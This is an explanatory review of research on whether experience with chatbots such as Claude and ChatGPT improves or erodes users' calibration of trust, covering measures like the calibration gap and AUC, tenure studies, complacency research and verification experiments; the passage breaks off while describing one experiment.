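# Whether experience with chatbots improves or erodes users' calibration over time

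## What it means for a user to be calibrated, and how change over time is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get some answers wrong, usually in the same fluent, confident prose as the right ones. A user's calibration is how closely their belief about a chatbot's reliability matches its actual reliability, both overall and for each kind of task. For example, a user who expects four in five answers to be correct is well calibrated overall if the chatbot gets four in five right.

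Months of use might improve people's calibration, since they see the model succeed and fail, or erode it, since a tool that mostly works gives them little reason to look closely. Few researchers have measured calibration itself. Most have measured related things: how much people say they trust a model, how often they act on its answers or check them, or how well they do with its help.

The problem and most of its vocabulary are older than chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automated systems, describes two opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

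### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is a belief or attitude about a model's reliability, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the model produced. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have a low opinion of a system but have to rely on it anyway. Their review of 22 experiments starts from recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI advice when they should.

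Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an action rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, regardless of how they would answer a trust questionnaire.

Reliance is hard to measure because people often agree with an AI when they would have reached the same answer anyway. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore count only cases of disagreement. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. They then split the resulting losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following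 it on the wrong occasions.

Take ten questions on which a person and a model disagree, the model being right on six and the person on four. Someone who follows the model six times has exactly the right rate. If only three of those six are cases where the model was right, though, the person ends with four correct answers, two fewer than they would have got by following the model every time. All of that loss is discrimination loss. (On the ordinary definition the same person overrelied three times, so the two vocabularies do not translate neatly.)

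The calculation requires a record of what the person would have answered alone, which ordinary chatbot use does not provide. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a simple count of acceptances cannot represent cases where a user accepts a model's argument but rejects its recommendation, or keeps one paragraph of a draft and drops the rest.

Checking is any effort to verify output, such as consulting a source, testing code, redoing the work, or questioning the model. Some checks reveal more than others. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, surveyed 199 researchers at a public university, interviewed 14, and read logs of their exchanges with models. Interviewees most often reported checking code by running it and looking over the output. Some accepted the model's own explanation of its code without opening the documentation. That counts as checking, but it does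 not provide ground-truth feedback, which means learning from a source other than the model whether the answer was correct. The distinction matters because an error that users don't notice cannot lower their opinion of the model.

### The calibration gap, and the user who cannot tell which answers are wrong

The simplest measure of a user's calibration is a subtraction:

> calibration gap = average believed probability that the answers are correct − share of answers that are correct

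A positive gap means that the user overestimates the model, a negative one that the user underestimates it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct. Her average belief matches the model's accuracy, so her gap is zero, but she can't tell which 20 answers are wrong. Ben gives 95% to each of the 80 correct answers and 20% to each of the 20 wrong ones. His average is also 80%, so his gap is zero too. If each has time to check 20 answers, Ben can find all 20 errors by checking the answers he rated lowest, while Ana has to pick at random and will find about four on average.

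Unlike Ana, Ben has discrimination, the ability to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often a user has more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ana scores 0.5 and Ben scores 1.

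In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both calibration and discrimination in the same people. They recruited 301 Americans online and gave each 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most conditions, its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated that probability on the multiple-choice questions, and their discrimination was barely better than chance (average AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, against 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence). Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not improve their ability to spot errors.

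The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which model confidence ran from low to high, so the error rates were far above those of everyday use. Each person also took part only once. The numbers are best read as proof that the two abilities can be measured separately, and as history otherwise. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for a different quantity, the distance between people's confidence and the model's own. The subtraction above compares people's confidence with the model's accuracy.)

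To measure calibration, they used the expected calibration error, which is stricter than the plain gap. It groups answers by the user's confidence, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences weighted by group size, so overestimates in one group don't cancel underestimates in another. Ana's error is zero, while Ben's is 8 percentage points because his confidence is a little too low for right answers and a little too high for wrong ones. Ben would still be more useful for checking work, because he is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

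Research on models' own confidence scores shows more clearly how many correct answers are lost when discrimination is weak. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means also withholding 52% of the correct ones. A person with an AUC near 0.6 who tried to filter a chatbot's answers the same way would presumably do worse.

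An average can also hide opposite errors on different kinds of task. Suppose a user is 80% confident in every answer, and the model is right 95% of the time on programming and 65% on legal citations. The gap between confidence and accuracy is −15 points on programming and +15 on citations, but zero over an even mix of the two. The expected calibration error is also zero, because every answer falls into the same confidence group. The user lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that matches the capabilities of particular functions and not only those of the whole system. Much of what a user could learn from experience with a general-purpose chatbot is how far to trust it on each kind of task.

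Published work uses these terms loosely. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns explainable AI, observes that many studies measure trust with a single global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticises researchers for defining trust calibration and appropriate reliance differently but measuring them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a prediction. A result reported as "trust calibration" may therefore describe an attitude or a behaviour, and only sometimes compares belief with accuracy.

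### When less checking is the right response

It is tempting to read a fall in checking as a fall in calibration. Simple arithmetic shows why that does not follow. If a check catches every error, it pays whenever

> error rate × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose an uncaught error takes 50 minutes to repair and a check takes 5 minutes. At a 20% error rate, a check saves an average of 10 minutes of repair, twice the time it takes. At a 4% error rate, it saves an average of only 2 minutes, so the user does better to skip it. The break-even error rate is 10%.

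Suppose a user checked everything last year and checks nothing today. If a better model has cut the error rate from 20% to 4%, they were right to stop, and they gain 3 minutes per task. If the error rate is still 20% but they now believe it is 4%, they lose 5 minutes per task and probably don't know it. Their checking record looks the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires measuring the model's actual accuracy on their tasks.

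These inputs vary. If an error wastes 500 minutes instead of 50, checking is worthwhile again at a 4% error rate. If an error wastes 50 minutes but a check catches only half the errors, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 20%. A user with good discrimination can also spend the 5 minutes only on answers that look doubtful, instead of checking everything or nothing.

In research on older automation, complacency means reduced monitoring of an automated system that has seemed reliable. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that it occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, so checking the system takes attention away from other tasks. Better automation does not always justify less monitoring, however. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often operators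 in a flight simulation should look at an automated task, and the best pattern was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. Whether a more reliable system deserves fewer checks depends on the consequences of checking and not checking in the particular job, so a researcher needs to know these before calling reduced checking complacent or sensible.

### The target moves

Autopilots changed slowly. Companies replace the models behind their chatbots again and again, and a user may notice little more than a new name in a menu. Because the gap is a difference, it can change from either side:

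> change in calibration gap = change in belief − change in accuracy

A user's calibration can change even when their beliefs don't, because the model may change. Suppose a model gets 80% of users' questions right in spring, and in autumn the company replaces it with one that gets 96% right. A user who correctly believed 80% in spring, and still believes it, now underestimates the model by 16 points. A user who always believed 96% goes from a 16-point overestimate to perfect calibration. Accuracy also depends on what people ask, so a user who brings harder problems to a better model may get wrong answers as often as before.

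Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows changes in capability as they occur. When it is low, trust reflects only the long-run trend. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) proposes defining appropriate trust as calibrated trust that a person maintains over multiple interactions. A study of whether experience improves calibration would therefore need to measure both belief and accuracy on at least two dates, which hardly any studies do.

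### How studies try to capture change

Six designs recur, and they differ mainly in what they leave open.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | What people believe or report doing at one date, and which answers go together | Any change over time; which of two linked things came first |
| Comparison by tenure (time since sign-up, or sessions completed) | How experienced and new users differ while using the same models | Whether experience made the difference |
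| Repeated cross-section (same questions, new sample each time) | How the average of a population moves | Whether any individual changed, since people join and leave the population |
| Panel (same people, measured repeatedly) | Change within individuals | Its cause, if models or tasks changed too; what became of people who dropped out |
| Repeated-session experiment | The effect of repeated use at a known error rate, with feedback under the researcher's control | Whether the effect holds over months of ordinary use |
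| Usage logs | What people did, over long periods and in large numbers | What they believed, what they checked elsewhere, and usually whether the answer was right |

Surveys are common because they are easy to run. One well-known survey links confidence in AI to less critical thinking, but a single survey cannot establish which causes the other. Even a large survey also can't capture the errors people missed, because they don't know about them. O'Brien's interviewees were mostly confident that they would catch mistakes in generated code, but the logs of their work contained several cases where the model had introduced unintended behaviour that could affect their science. This finding concerns overconfidence in checking at one point in time, among a few volunteers at one university, but it is still a good reason to collect data on what people do as well as what they report.

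Logs have the opposite weakness, because they record follow-up questions and clicks on sources but miss checks made outside the conversation, such as looking in a textbook. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may signal overreliance. By the arithmetic above, it is also a sensible way to use a model that is right 96% of the time when its mistakes do little harm.

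Experiments come closest to measuring calibration, because researchers can plant errors and so know which answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using planted errors to plot how often people rely on answers against how often the answers are correct. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a 2023 survey of trust research, adds measurements before, during and after a series of interactions. But experiments are artificial. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, and nearly all asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Experimenters who tell participants after each round whether the answer was right also give them feedback that they may not get in daily life.

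Comparing users by how long they have used a chatbot requires the most caution, because the results are easily mistaken for measurements of learning. The general problem is selection, because people who adopt a tool early or use it heavily differ from others before they first use it. Survivorship bias is the form of selection that occurs when dissatisfied users leave.

Comparing experienced users with newcomers can show a difference even when nobody has learned anything, because some users leave. For example, 100 people might sign up on the same day, half with tasks on which the model succeeds 90% of the time and half with tasks on which it succeeds 60% of the time. Their average success rate is 75%. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second remain a year later, the average rises to 82.5%. If this year's newcomers resemble last year's, the experienced users' success rate will be 7.5 points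 higher than theirs. The bias can go in the opposite direction when the outcome is calibration. If the people who leave are the ones who noticed the errors, the remaining users will be unusually trusting, and experience will seem to have made people credulous.

A panel study avoids comparing different people, provided that enough participants stay in it, but the model can still change during the study. If participants' trust rises over six months in which the model also improved, they may have become complacent, or their trust may have risen in line with the improvement. Only measuring the model's accuracy on the participants' own tasks can distinguish the two.

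Researchers disagree about what these methods will find. Some expect people to learn where models fail by using them, because users see enough failures to form a folk theory (an informal explanation of how a model works and where it goes wrong) that matches the model's real weaknesses. Others expect checking to weaken with use, because people grow complacent when a model has seemed reliable, whether or not it is. Still others expect experienced users to check differently, testing and questioning selected parts of the output instead of redoing all of it as they once did, so that anyone who only counts checks would mistake this change for neglect.

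## The view that people learn where models fail by using them

People learn how most tools fail by using them, and chatbot users get plenty of practice. A programmer asks for a function, runs it and gets an error message. A traveller asks for a museum's opening hours and arrives to find it shut. Neither set out to test the model, but each has learned something about it. On the optimistic view, after months of this a user knows which tasks to give the model, how to word a request and which answers to check.

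For people to learn where models fail by using them, ordinary use has to expose errors, users have to change what they ask or how they ask it, and the changes have to last. There is some evidence for each step, but most of it concerns users' behaviour or success rather than their calibration.

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using aggregated usage data that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave outside researchers in a pilot. The lab found that friction was common and often productive. Users saw how Claude had attempted a task, worked out where it had misunderstood them, and clarified what they wanted. They also usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim, which gave them another chance to notice faults. But misunderstood requests are the easiest failures to spot, because users know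 what they asked for. A wrong date in a fluent summary causes no friction, and the argument is weakest on whether people ever discover such errors.

### Long-standing Claude users succeed more often

The best numbers for learning by doing come from *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, between 5 and 12 February. It counted users as high-tenure if they had signed up at least six months earlier and compared them with everyone else. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. (Anthropic's summary puts the difference at 10%, which is a relative figure.)

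High-tenure users were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their prompts took more schooling to understand. They more often went back and forth with Claude over a piece of work, and much less often gave it an instruction and left it to do the rest. Anthropic had earlier suggested the opposite, that sophisticated users would automate more. High-tenure users may stay more involved because they have seen Claude go wrong, but harder tasks may also just take more rounds.

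To test simpler explanations for the gap in success, Anthropic ran three regressions of this form:

> success (1 or 0) = baseline + β × high tenure (1 or 0) + controls + error

Here β is the gap between the two groups once the controls have done their work.

| Controls | Gap (β) | Explanation that the controls remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 5 points | None |
| Kind of task | about 3 points | Experienced users bring kinds of task that Claude handles better |
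| Kind of task, model, use case, language and country | about 4 points | Experienced users also pick stronger models, have other purposes, or write from other places and in other languages |

Controlling for task means comparing experienced users and newcomers on the same kind of request. Suppose Claude succeeds on 80% of editing requests and 60% of legal questions, no matter who asks. If editing makes up three-quarters of experienced users' requests and half of newcomers', the experienced users succeed 75% of the time and the newcomers 70%. That 5-point gap involves no difference in skill, and it disappears when the groups are compared on editing and legal questions separately. Anthropic made this comparison within tasks from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, and within narrower clusters such as financial analysis of specific companies. The gap in Anthropic's data shrank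 but did not disappear, so the mix of tasks accounts for roughly two of its five points.

The difference then widened slightly when Anthropic added the remaining controls. Within the same kind of task, experienced users were apparently more often in situations where Claude does worse, which had hidden part of the difference.

A person who learns where Claude fails can stop bringing it those tasks. That raises their success rate by changing their mix of tasks, but controlling for task removes this effect. The 3 or 4 points that remain are therefore closer to a measure of how well people do once they have chosen a task than of whether they know where Claude fails.

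Users' choice of model offers a little evidence on whether they know where models fail. Among paying Claude.ai users, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, against 45% of educational tasks. The Opus share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task pays in the labour market. People who switch to a stronger model for harder work seem to expect the weaker one to do it poorly. They may also be rationing their usage to stay within its limits, and Anthropic did not ask them what they expected or check whether they were right.

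### Why the gap need not be learning

Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Anthropic produces such measures by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts, according to the Index's January report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026). If a user accepts a false answer and leaves satisfied, the transcript may look like a success, especially to a model that would make the same mistake. Anthropic has warned that results from its analysis tool depend on how a researcher words the question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

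Such labels can be unreliable. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label whether conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot had completed the user's task. On a validation sample, two human annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time, and the model agreed with one of them 52% of the time and with the other 39%. The sample over-represented rare labels, and the researchers estimate agreement of 72% and 81% across all conversations. Many conversations the model marked incomplete contained no concrete task, such as a user typing only "Hi", so Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion as a proxy for how concrete the task was. Anthropic's measure uses a different model and different questions, and may well be better. But if it shares this weakness, part of the gap shows only that experienced users say what they want more clearly.

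Experienced users may also differ from newer ones for reasons other than experience. Anthropic notes that it cannot see people who signed up a year ago and have since left, so survivorship could produce some of the gap, and that early adopters may be more technical. The requests with the longest average tenure included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the shortest included haikus and sports scores. Anthropic argues that its regressions rule out simple versions of this problem. That argument holds for differences in the kinds of task, but the controls describe the conversation and the user's location, not the user's ability, so people who signed up early may have been better at the same tasks from their first day.

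Skill at the job itself is an obvious candidate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that Claude did more work per instruction when people brought more domain expertise to a session. An accountant with twenty years' practice who is new to Claude may get more out of it than a novice accountant who has had an account for a year.

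A higher success rate would not show better calibration, even if it came entirely from learning. Suppose a user's success rate rises from 70% to 75% over a year, while the rate they expect rises from 75% to 90%. They have become better at using the model, but they now overestimate their success rate by 15 points instead of 5.

### Following the same people

Comparing each user with their own past would remove most of the doubts about who stays and who signs up early. The next edition of the Index, from June 2026, does not do this. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 people to a sample of their recent sessions, but used tenure only as a control and described it as a proxy for enthusiasm. The March edition had instead treated tenure as a possible sign of learning.

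In the June survey, people who more often handed whole tasks to AI also thought it could do a larger share of their work. Anthropic suggests that delegating may show people what AI can complete, or that people who already believe in AI's abilities may be more willing to delegate. Nobody tested whether the estimates were correct, so the finding doesn't show how well calibrated these people were. No newer edition of the Index seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026, when Anthropic's page for it still listed 26 June as the last update.

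Two later studies from the company track individuals but don't measure calibration. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed Claude users in March and again in September about life satisfaction and related feelings. The technology news site Diario TI reported that only 28% of them completed the second survey, and that those who had cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out. A panel study of calibration would face the same survivorship problem.

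In the most direct test of learning, Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the preceding three months, so that most would be new to it, and sampled evenly across activity levels, from people active on one day to people active on 50 or more. The heaviest users had higher task completion rates than light users and wrote more complex messages, much as long-standing Claude users differ from newcomers, but they already differed from light users early on. Over time, individuals' completion rates rose by only 0 to 2% and the complexity of their messages by 6 to 10%, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

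If heavy users are also the ones who stay, this is a good reason to doubt that learning explains most of Anthropic's gap. It is weaker evidence about what users believe. The chatbot was a 2024 product, the completion label was weak, and the study tracked broad features of conversations. A user who had learned never to trust Copilot's citations could look the same in this data as one who hadn't.

There is firmer evidence that adjustments last. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 sessions by 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024. They separated the content of each request from the reusable wording around it. Users settled on their wording within a handful of sessions, and phrases from their early sessions were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. Both good and bad habits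 would persist, because people who have settled on a way of asking rarely try alternatives.

More encouragingly, they also found that users began to vary their wording again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Experimenting after an update at least gives users a chance to replace what they knew about the old model. Still, the study identified users by internet address, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents unusually skilled users. The study also measured how people phrase requests, which may change even if their beliefs don't.

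### Frequent users can recognise AI-written text

Frequent users acquire at least one skill that newcomers lack, which is recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or a model. Four rarely or never used language models for writing, and five often did. On the first 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, the infrequent users flagged 56.7% of the AI-written articles but also about half of the human ones, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. The frequent users flagged 92.7% of the AI-written articles and only about 4% of the human ones. The five frequent users judged 300 articles in all, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-Pro, and their majority vote was wrong once.

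The researchers gave the frequent users no training and never told them which answers were wrong, so exposure seems to have been enough. The infrequent users performed near chance but did not realize it, rating their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. These results support the learning view about as strongly as a small study can.

The study is very small, though. One of the first five recruits, who edited AI-generated text every day, did almost perfectly, so the researchers sought out four more people with similar backgrounds. Their professional experience with prose may explain some of the result. The skill also didn't always carry over to new models. One of the five caught 86.7% of the GPT-4o articles but only 16.7% of those by o1-Pro, and none once the researchers had instructed o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

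More importantly, recognising a model's style does not help with recognising its errors. A clue changes the odds that an answer is wrong according to Bayes' rule:

> odds of error after seeing the clue = odds of error before × (how often wrong answers contain it ÷ how often right answers contain it)

Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 60% of AI-written articles and 5% of human ones. It is then twelve times as common in AI text, so its presence is strong evidence that an AI wrote the article. But if it appears in 60% of the model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the fraction in the formula is 1 and seeing the word doesn't change the odds of error. Someone who can identify AI prose perfectly could still have an AUC of 0.5 when telling a chatbot's correct answers from its mistakes, because both are AI-written.

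The two kinds of learning also need different information. Readers can pick up a model's stylistic habits just by reading, because the habits appear in both right and wrong answers. To learn what errors look like, they have to know which answers were wrong. The frequent users in the study relied mostly on vocabulary and sentence structure, and Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important cue. The two skills overlap in some cases. For example, some participants flagged quotations in which every expert sounded the same, and an invented quotation is a factual error as well as a stylistic habit, but many wrong answers have no stylistic sign like this.

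### A result that would confirm the view

To test this view convincingly, researchers would need to recruit people when they sign up for a chatbot and ask them at intervals how likely the model is to get various kinds of their own tasks right. Someone other than the model would score its answers. The researchers would also need to keep questioning people who had stopped using the chatbot, and to measure accuracy again whenever the company replaced the model. If the view is correct, each person's estimates should move towards the model's actual accuracy on each kind of task, and they should get better at spotting its wrong answers. The change should be largest for people whose work exposes errors quickly.

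The user described earlier was 80% confident in every answer, although the model was right on 95% of programming questions and 65% of legal citations. After six months with the same model, that user's confidence should be around 93% for programming and 68% for legal citations. If they get successful answers more often but are still 80% confident in both, they have learned to write better prompts without learning where the model fails.

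## The view that regular use weakens checking

The learning view depends on users noticing errors. On the opposing view, regular use slowly ends the habit of checking for them. A new user who asks a chatbot to summarise a long report may also read the report, to be safe. The summary turns out to be fine, and so do the next twenty. By then the user only skims the report, and a few months later doesn't open it at all. As far as the user can tell, nothing has gone wrong, and the work takes half the time.

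Long before chatbots existed, human-factors researchers described this pattern in people who monitor machines. Two studies of chatbot users are consistent with it, but each observed its users only once, so neither shows that anyone's checking declined with experience.

### How a habit of checking fades

On this view, checking an answer takes effort and usually finds no error, because most answers are right. Skipping a check saves time immediately, whereas the harm from missed errors is rare and often comes much later. So users skip more and more checks, until they no longer think to check.

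If a model gets 4% of answers wrong and a user's checks catch every error, the chance that 20 checks in a row find nothing is 0.96 to the power of 20, or 44%. If the checks catch only half the errors, the chance rises to 67%. Even a conscientious user can go for weeks without finding an error.

Skipping checks also changes how many errors the user sees. If errors come to light only through checking, then

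> errors noticed per answer = error rate × share of answers checked × share of errors that a check catches

On this view, less checking and worse calibration reinforce each other. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a user's checks catch half the errors, they will notice five errors in 100 answers by checking them all. If they start checking only one answer in five, they will notice one. A user who goes by how often they have seen the model fail will conclude that it has become much more reliable, although it hasn't changed, and will see even less reason to check. Dividing the errors they noticed by the number of answers they checked would give one in 20 in both cases, but few people keep that tally. The effect is weaker for tasks such as programming, where some errors become obvious without checking.

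Users can also check a chatbot's answers less while staying well calibrated about its accuracy. Many drivers stop looking over their shoulder even though they know their car has a blind spot. Likewise, a user might correctly say that a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong and still paste its answers into an email without reading them.

### Practice and training do not remove the effect

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, covers complacency and a related problem called automation bias. People with automation bias make two kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect. In an error of omission, they miss something because the aid did not point it out, as when a lawyer asks a chatbot to list the risky clauses in a contract and overlooks one that it left out. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice, as when a lawyer cites a case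 that the chatbot invented.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This makes it less likely that chatbot users will become more careful by themselves, since months of ordinary use are mostly simple practice. They give attention a central role in both problems, which would explain why expertise offers so little protection, because an expert busy with other tasks looks away from the machine just as a novice does.

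Handing control back to the operator from time to time may work better. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that this can prevent complacency. Its computer simulation of human operators reproduces the benefit, along with the effects of task complexity and of variation in the automation's reliability. For a chatbot user, the nearest equivalent would be to do an occasional task without the chatbot, which most people have no particular reason to do.

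It is uncertain how far these findings apply to chatbots. In a classic complacency experiment, a machine runs by itself while people attend to something else, whereas a chatbot user has asked a question and is presumably reading the answer. Research on decision aids is a closer match, because it also involves a person receiving advice and deciding whether to take it. Complacency also depends on competing tasks, which an office worker with a deadline has but someone asking idle questions at home may not.

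### A survey of 319 knowledge workers

The best-known evidence about chatbots comes from a survey reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Lee, Sarkar and colleagues used Prolific, an online research platform, to recruit people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They kept 319 responses after removing 14 for low effort. Almost all the participants used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35.

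Each person described three real occasions when they had used AI for work, ideally one where they created something, one where they looked for information and one where they wanted advice. This produced 936 usable examples. After the researchers showed them what would count as critical thinking, such as checking the tone of a generated email or the accuracy of a piece of code, participants said whether they had done any in each example and explained their answer. They answered yes for 555 examples, or 59%.

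They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Separate questionnaires measured their general trust in generative AI and their general tendency to reflect on their work.

Lee and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes, meaning the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no:

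> log odds of critical thinking = baseline + personal baseline + sum of (coefficient × predictor)

The personal baseline accounts for differences in how readily people say yes, which matters because each person contributed up to three examples. A coefficient of zero would mean a predictor made no difference.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds multiply by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI at this task (per point) | −0.69 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
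| Confidence in oneself at this task (per point) | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.026 |
| Confidence in evaluating the output (per point) | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.046 |
| Tendency to reflect (per standard deviation) | 0.52 | 1.68 | below 0.001 |
| General trust in generative AI (per standard deviation) | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.967 |

Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. All else equal, someone with an 80% chance of reporting it at the lowest level of confidence (odds of 4 to 1) would have about a 20% chance four points higher (odds of 1 to 4). People reported more critical thinking on tasks they felt able to do or judge themselves. Age, gender and the kind of task made no significant difference.

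Participants also rated how much effort various mental activities took with AI compared with doing them without it, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They reported less effort for evaluating and checking quality in 55% of the examples where the question applied, compared with 79% for understanding and organising information. Greater confidence in the AI was associated with less effort on five of the six activities, most strongly on evaluation, where the coefficient was −0.23 per point of confidence. This amounts to a difference of nearly one step on the five-step effort scale between the lowest and highest confidence. General trust was not associated with the yes-or-no answers, but it was associated with less effort on evaluation and three other activities.

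Participants' own explanations often resemble the mechanism described above. The researchers counted 83 people whose trust in AI, or reliance on it, discouraged them from reflecting, in some cases because it had done well on similar tasks. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do that, and "just never thought about it". Another 44, including a sales representative with a daily quota, mentioned lack of time, which fits the role of competing tasks in complacency.

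### What the survey leaves open

The survey is good evidence that workers say they think less critically about output when they are confident in the AI, but much weaker evidence that regular use weakens checking.

All the answers are self-reported, and Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into critical thinking about it. The study also counted setting a clear goal and rewording a prompt as critical thinking, so a person could answer yes without having verified anything. Someone who reads a draft closely and decides to change nothing has used their judgement, but may not think of that as a separate activity to report.

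Confidence in AI is not the same as experience with it. Everyone in the sample already used AI every week, and the regression did not include how long they had used it as a predictor. Confidence may grow with use, but it may also come from advertising or from having easy tasks. Checking less could also be a cause of confidence rather than a result of it, because people who don't check find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose confidence. Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation, and they recommend studies that follow people over time.

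Most importantly for calibration, nobody measured whether the output was correct, so a participant who gave the AI 5 out of 5 and skipped the check may have judged it accurately.

This leaves room for a more favourable reading, since a well-calibrated user would also think less critically about output where the AI is more reliable. The coefficients are compatible with that reading. Confidence in the AI at the particular task predicted whether people thought critically, while their general trust in AI did not, which is roughly what one would expect if people adjust to the task. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that the task ratings had already captured whatever general trust would have explained. Many participants also said that they adjusted to the stakes. Fear of a bad outcome prompted 116 of them to think critically, whereas 55 didn't because the task was trivial. A nurse compared a ChatGPT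 pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines, a level of checking that few people would think necessary for a social media post.

Lee and colleagues are more wary of saving critical thinking for important occasions. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need to handle exceptions. If this applies to chatbots, skipping any one check might be sensible, but skipping many could leave users unable to check when it matters. The survey did not test anyone's skill, so this remains a prediction. It did find that 58 participants had trouble inspecting AI responses, for instance because they didn't know the subject. Such people may skip a check because they find it difficult, rather than because they have decided it isn't worth the time.

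Even a user who is right to skip checks today would be at risk if the model got worse, which supports the warning by Ibrahim and colleagues about relying heavily on chatbots with little verification. A few spot checks would give some protection. If the error rate jumped to 20%, a user who thoroughly checked one answer in ten would find the first error after about 50 answers on average, while a user who never checked might never find out.

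### An experiment that recorded who checked

Lee and colleagues relied on self-reports, whereas *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded what people did. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each already showing an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For every participant, the chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could open a Google search with a button beside the chatbot, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

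The questions were hard because the researchers chose ones on which online sources conflict. One asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory, not a country. Half the participants got a chatbot with a neutral tone and half got a warm one that used emojis and called each question amazing.

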